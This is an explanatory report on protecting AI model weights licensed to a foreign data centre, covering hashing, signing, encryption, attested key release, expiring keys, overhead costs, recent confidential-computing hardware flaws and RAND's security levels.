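Suppose the developer licenses a one-terabyte model to the Bangkok data centre. The developer first computes a *hash*, a short number that a standard formula derives from the whole file. The common formula SHA-256 produces a 64-character hash for a file of any size, and changing a single weight produces a completely different hash. If both parties get the same hash, they have the same file for all practical purposes. The hash doesn't show who trained the model or what it can do. It is also a poor way to search for stolen copies, because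 a thief can avoid detection by slightly altering one weight.

Developers often make smaller versions of a model by rounding its weights, and each version has its own hash. In *Attestable Audits* (2025), a design for testing confidential models, the protected machine rounds the weights and signs a statement linking the original model's hash to the smaller version's. Without such a statement, an auditor would have trouble proving that the smaller file came from the licensed model.

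Next, the developer *signs* the hash, much as a chip signs a challenge, so that anyone can confirm who vouched for the file. A model usually has several files, so the format published by OpenSSF, an open-source security foundation, puts one signature on a list of all the files and their hashes. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* announced version 1.0 of a free tool for this. NVIDIA signs each version of its models in the OpenSSF format, and IBM has published signed versions of its Granite models.

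Google (2025) promotes signatures mainly to protect users from tampered models. In an export, signatures could also help an official confirm that the developer sent the model named in the licence. But they don't prevent copying, and a stolen copy has the same valid signature as the original.

The developer then encrypts the file and sets the conditions for releasing the key. Encryption may also postpone the legal export. It protects the weights only while the key stays secret. If the operator saves the encrypted file in 2027 and the key leaks in 2030, the operator can read the weights then.

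A machine has to decrypt a model's weights to run it. Confidential computing confines the decrypted weights to a protected part of the hardware, often called a trusted execution environment, which the computer's owner can't read through the operating system. The *Confidential Computing Primer* from Cohere, a Canadian AI developer, explains that protecting the CPU isn't enough, because the weights also pass through the AI chip's memory. Recent data-centre chips therefore protect their own memory too.

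The machine now *attests* to its hardware and to the software it has loaded. According to *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), an NVIDIA chip derives its signing key partly from measurements of its firmware, so a chip with altered firmware would sign with a different key. A valid attestation shows that the approved software started on genuine hardware, but that software may still contain a flaw.

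A verifier compares the evidence with the developer's policy. In NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow*, it rejects old evidence, unexpected firmware or software, disabled security features and revoked certificates. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) points out that the strength of the evidence also depends on how recent the list of approved versions is. A list from last month may still include firmware in which researchers have since found a vulnerability.

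If everything matches, the server releases the key into the protected environment. Both sides can make this check. In *Bilateral Protection for Private LoRA Inference with Intel TDX* (2026), the owner of a small private add-on to a public model withholds its key, and the customer withholds their data, until each has verified the machine. The paper distinguishes these checks from checks on the decrypted file's structure, which can detect damage but come too late to keep the file secret.

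The key server logs the request, the evidence, the decision and the time. An investigator can use the log to determine when the machine could first read the weights, but not what happened to them afterwards. The log is reliable only if the people who run the server are honest. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* lists a compromised key-release administrator among the dangers that confidential computing does not cover. The developer could require two people to approve every policy change, and could send each log entry to an outside auditor the same day.

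Finally, the verifier can *repeat* the attestation while the model runs. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) describes a system that hashes the weights once at startup and reuses that hash in all later attestations. This is sensible, because hashing a terabyte at two gigabytes per second takes more than eight minutes. But the later attestations depend on the hardware having kept the weights unchanged since startup.

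### One transfer and three times to check

On 1 March 2027, the developer checks the Bangkok machine at 09:00 and finds nothing wrong. At 09:05 it starts sending the encrypted file over a one-gigabit-per-second connection. At 10:00, during the transfer, the operator restarts the machine with altered software that saves any decrypted weights to a drive. The transfer ends at 11:18.

If the developer relies on the 09:00 check and sends the key at 11:20, the operator gets a readable copy of the weights. Requesting a new attestation at 11:20 prevents this, because the altered software produces the wrong measurement and the developer keeps the key in California.

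*Attestable Audits* describes a method that makes an early check safer. The protected machine creates its own key pair and attests to the public key, which the developer uses to encrypt the model so that only this machine can decrypt it. If the private key exists only in protected memory, restarting the machine destroys the key, and the encrypted model can no longer be opened. A legitimate restart during the transfer would also destroy the key, so the developer may have to encrypt and send everything again. With a separate key server, the developer would only have to repeat the check.

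Suppose the operator never restarts the machine, and it passes the 11:20 check and receives the key. Loading the weights takes about five minutes. At 11:40 an intruder uses an undiscovered flaw to start copying them to a drive at five gigabytes per second, and finishes at 11:43. The next hourly attestation is at 12:20, 37 minutes after the copying ends. Even an attestation at 11:41 might look normal, because it covers the software that the machine loaded at launch, and an intruder may be able to read the memory without changing that software.

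| Check | What it can stop | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| 09:00, before sending | Sending the file to an unsuitable machine | The altered software at 10:00 |
| 11:20, at key release | Decryption by the altered software | The copy made from 11:40 to 11:43 |
| 12:20 and hourly afterwards | Further use after a failed check, if the software then stops | A copy that already exists |

The check at key release is the most valuable of the three because it is the last before the weights become readable. The early check takes little effort and prevents the operator from collecting encrypted files that might become readable later. Hourly checks could reveal a restart with different software or a certificate that the manufacturer has revoked, and the developer could then withhold the next version of the model.

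### What an expiring key can stop

Suppose the Bangkok licence ends on 31 March and the key server refuses all requests from 1 April. From then on, the operator can't reopen the file after restarting the machine or load the model on a second machine. The developer can also encrypt the next version with a new key, so a leak of the old key doesn't expose the new weights.

But the expiry date only limits when the server will hand out the decryption key. The key itself contains no date, so someone who extracted it in March can still use it years later on a saved copy of the encrypted file. A machine that stays on after 31 March also still has readable weights in memory.

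The developer could write the protected software to erase the weights on a running machine unless a new signed permission arrives every hour. An operator who removed this rule would change the software's measurement and fail the next attestation. The software would also need a clock that the operator can't set back. Honest customers would lose service whenever their connection to the key server failed, so the developer might allow a six-hour grace period. A thief could copy a terabyte in far less time than that, so the rule would help against unlicensed use but do almost nothing to prevent theft.

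A simpler design would restart the machine and reload the weights for each renewal. In *The Serialized Bridge*, Yin and Wang (2026) found that loading a model with about 120 billion weights on NVIDIA's B300 chips took 287 seconds with the default software and 8.4 seconds with their own. Reloading every hour would take up about 8% of the machine's time with the default software and 0.2% with theirs.

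### Products and running costs

Companies already sell most of the parts for this check. Microsoft's *Secure Key Release feature with AKV and Azure Confidential Computing (ACC)* describes a cloud service that releases a key only to an attested environment, under a policy the customer sets when creating the key. Cohere runs its models in a product that attests both the CPU and the AI chip, so customers can verify the machine. NVIDIA says the biggest risk to model suppliers is that the infrastructure owner will steal the weights, and it offers a standard design that keeps the model encrypted until attestation succeeds.

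Google Cloud also offers its Gemini models inside customers' own data centres, on servers with NVIDIA's Blackwell chips. NVIDIA says the chips' confidential computing makes this possible. A leading developer is therefore willing to put closed weights in buildings it doesn't own. This is good evidence that the method is practical, but weaker evidence that it would stop a determined thief.

NVIDIA's published procedure puts the key server on the operator's premises. This suits a customer that keeps its machines off the internet, but the developer can't monitor each request from abroad or withdraw permission immediately. For an export to a buyer that officials don't fully trust, the key server should stay outside the buyer's control, even if that rules out some offline sites.

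Protection also slows the machine, and how much depends heavily on the software. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, measured a performance loss on B200 chips of about 1–3% when running well-configured models, 30–40% when the standard settings were unsuitable, and 10–13% in training. They work for Confidential.ai, which has an interest in low figures, and they did not measure the time for attestation or startup. Yin and Wang, of the confidential-computing company Phala, found losses of 13–27% on the B300. Changing one setting recovered 57% of the loss in one test, but most of their results come from single runs.

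In *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026) report throughput gaps of 11.5–20.2% on the older H100 as the number of simultaneous requests rises. They express the gaps as a percentage of the slower, protected speed, so the actual loss is about 10–17% of the unprotected speed. They advise operators to reserve 15–25% more capacity at first. At worst, a customer that needs 100 servers might have to buy 125. That is a serious expense for a cloud company, but it could be worthwhile to protect a model that cost $200 million to train.

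### Flaws found in 2025 and 2026

All of this depends on the hardware's protection, and independent researchers have repeatedly found flaws in it. The Hacker News' *New StackWarp Hardware Flaw Breaks AMD SEV-SNP Protections on Zen 1–5 CPUs* (2026) reports one that could let someone who controls a server run code inside the protected environment. AMD had released updates for most of the affected processors before the researchers published their findings in January 2026.

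In April 2026, researchers at ETH Zurich disclosed another flaw in AMD's protection that attackers could exploit without physical access. According to Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'*, the flaw could expose protected memory after a machine had passed attestation, and could also make a false attestation look valid. AMD issued firmware updates. The researchers had told AMD in August 2025, about eight months before customers learned of the flaw. A developer can require the updated firmware once it is available, but can't take back weights already released to a vulnerable machine.

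Physical attacks are harder to fix. In 2025, a team demonstrated one on the protection in current Intel and AMD server processors, with equipment that SecurityWeek reports would cost less than $1,000. The attack also undermined attestation for NVIDIA's chips, because that attestation relies on those processors. SC Media reports that neither Intel nor AMD planned to issue a fix. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) describes another, published in September 2026. NVIDIA states that confidential computing does not protect against physical attacks.

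It is also unclear how well the AI chips would resist someone who opened them. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) reports that the H100 doesn't encrypt its memory or its direct links to other chips, and that Blackwell chips encrypt both. Yin and Wang, however, describe the B300's memory as closed to outside access but unencrypted. They also say that when a model runs on several chips, attestation doesn't yet cover the software that manages the connections between them. A developer should get a clear answer from NVIDIA on both points before it sends valuable weights to a site it can't guard.

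### The machine's location and owner

A machine can pass every test above and still be in the wrong country because NVIDIA's attestation doesn't cover location, as *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* notes. A policy that accepts any genuine H100 could therefore accept a smuggled one. The policy should instead list the eight chips in the licensed server, and the key server should request a timed reply from a nearby landmark just before it releases the key.

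The developer also has to be sure it is sending the key to the machine it just checked. In July 2026, researchers led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden reported that someone could silently redirect a connection from a legitimate server to a compromised one. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* reports that they tested seven ways of tying the evidence to the connection and that none prevented this. Accepting only named chips should make redirection harder, since a compromised machine elsewhere would have to pass as one of them.

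Ownership needs a separate check, because the operator could change owners while the machine stayed the same. The developer could require a new ownership statement each month, compare it with the company register, and stop renewing the key if the two differed.

Attestation of the machine also does not identify the people who use it. In NVIDIA's division of duties, the business that runs the service decides who may send requests and how long to keep the logs. That business may be the one whose customers BIS wants to know about. The developer could include a customer list in the approved software and require its own signature for every addition, but a customer on the list could still pass its access to someone else.

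### Which attackers this addresses

RAND defines five security levels for protecting model weights, based on the attackers each should stop. *Security*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, describes level 1 as a defence against amateurs. Level 2 consists mainly of established good practice. Level 3 should stop criminal gangs and dishonest employees, and level 4 should stop most ordinary operations by leading state-backed groups. Level 5 should stop most of the few operations that the most capable states treat as top priorities. In 2024, RAND considered level 5 unattainable, and *SL5 Standard for AI Security* has since proposed a first set of requirements for it.

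Confidential computing first appears at level 4. RAND described it in mid-2024 as not ready for production, but the products from Microsoft, Cohere and Google have made that description out of date. Attested key release alone doesn't bring a developer to level 4, which also requires isolated storage, more guards and four independent layers of security. RAND warns that extra copies of the weights can defeat an otherwise thorough system. For example, a thief could take an unencrypted backup from an employee's laptop instead of attacking the server in Bangkok.

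RAND wrote its security levels for AI companies protecting their own weights. In an export, the thief may own the server room. A method that RAND recommends against foreign intelligence services could then fail against an ordinary company with $1,000 of equipment and a few skilled engineers. If the operator is honest, the same method gives useful protection against remote intruders and employees who can't physically reach the machine. If officials doubt the operator, the developer would need to either add guards or cameras that the operator doesn't control, or keep the weights at home and sell access over the internet.

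Level 4 also includes hardware that limits how fast data can leave the machine, which would make later checks more useful. At 10 megabits per second, a terabyte takes more than nine days to send, so even a daily check could catch a theft over the network before it was complete. The same connection could carry more than a million characters of text per second, which is enough for many customers but too slow for a busy video service. Some of the experts RAND consulted thought such limits extremely useful, while others expected them to hamper legitimate work without stopping thieves. The limits would not stop an operator who copied the weights to a drive and carried it out of the building.
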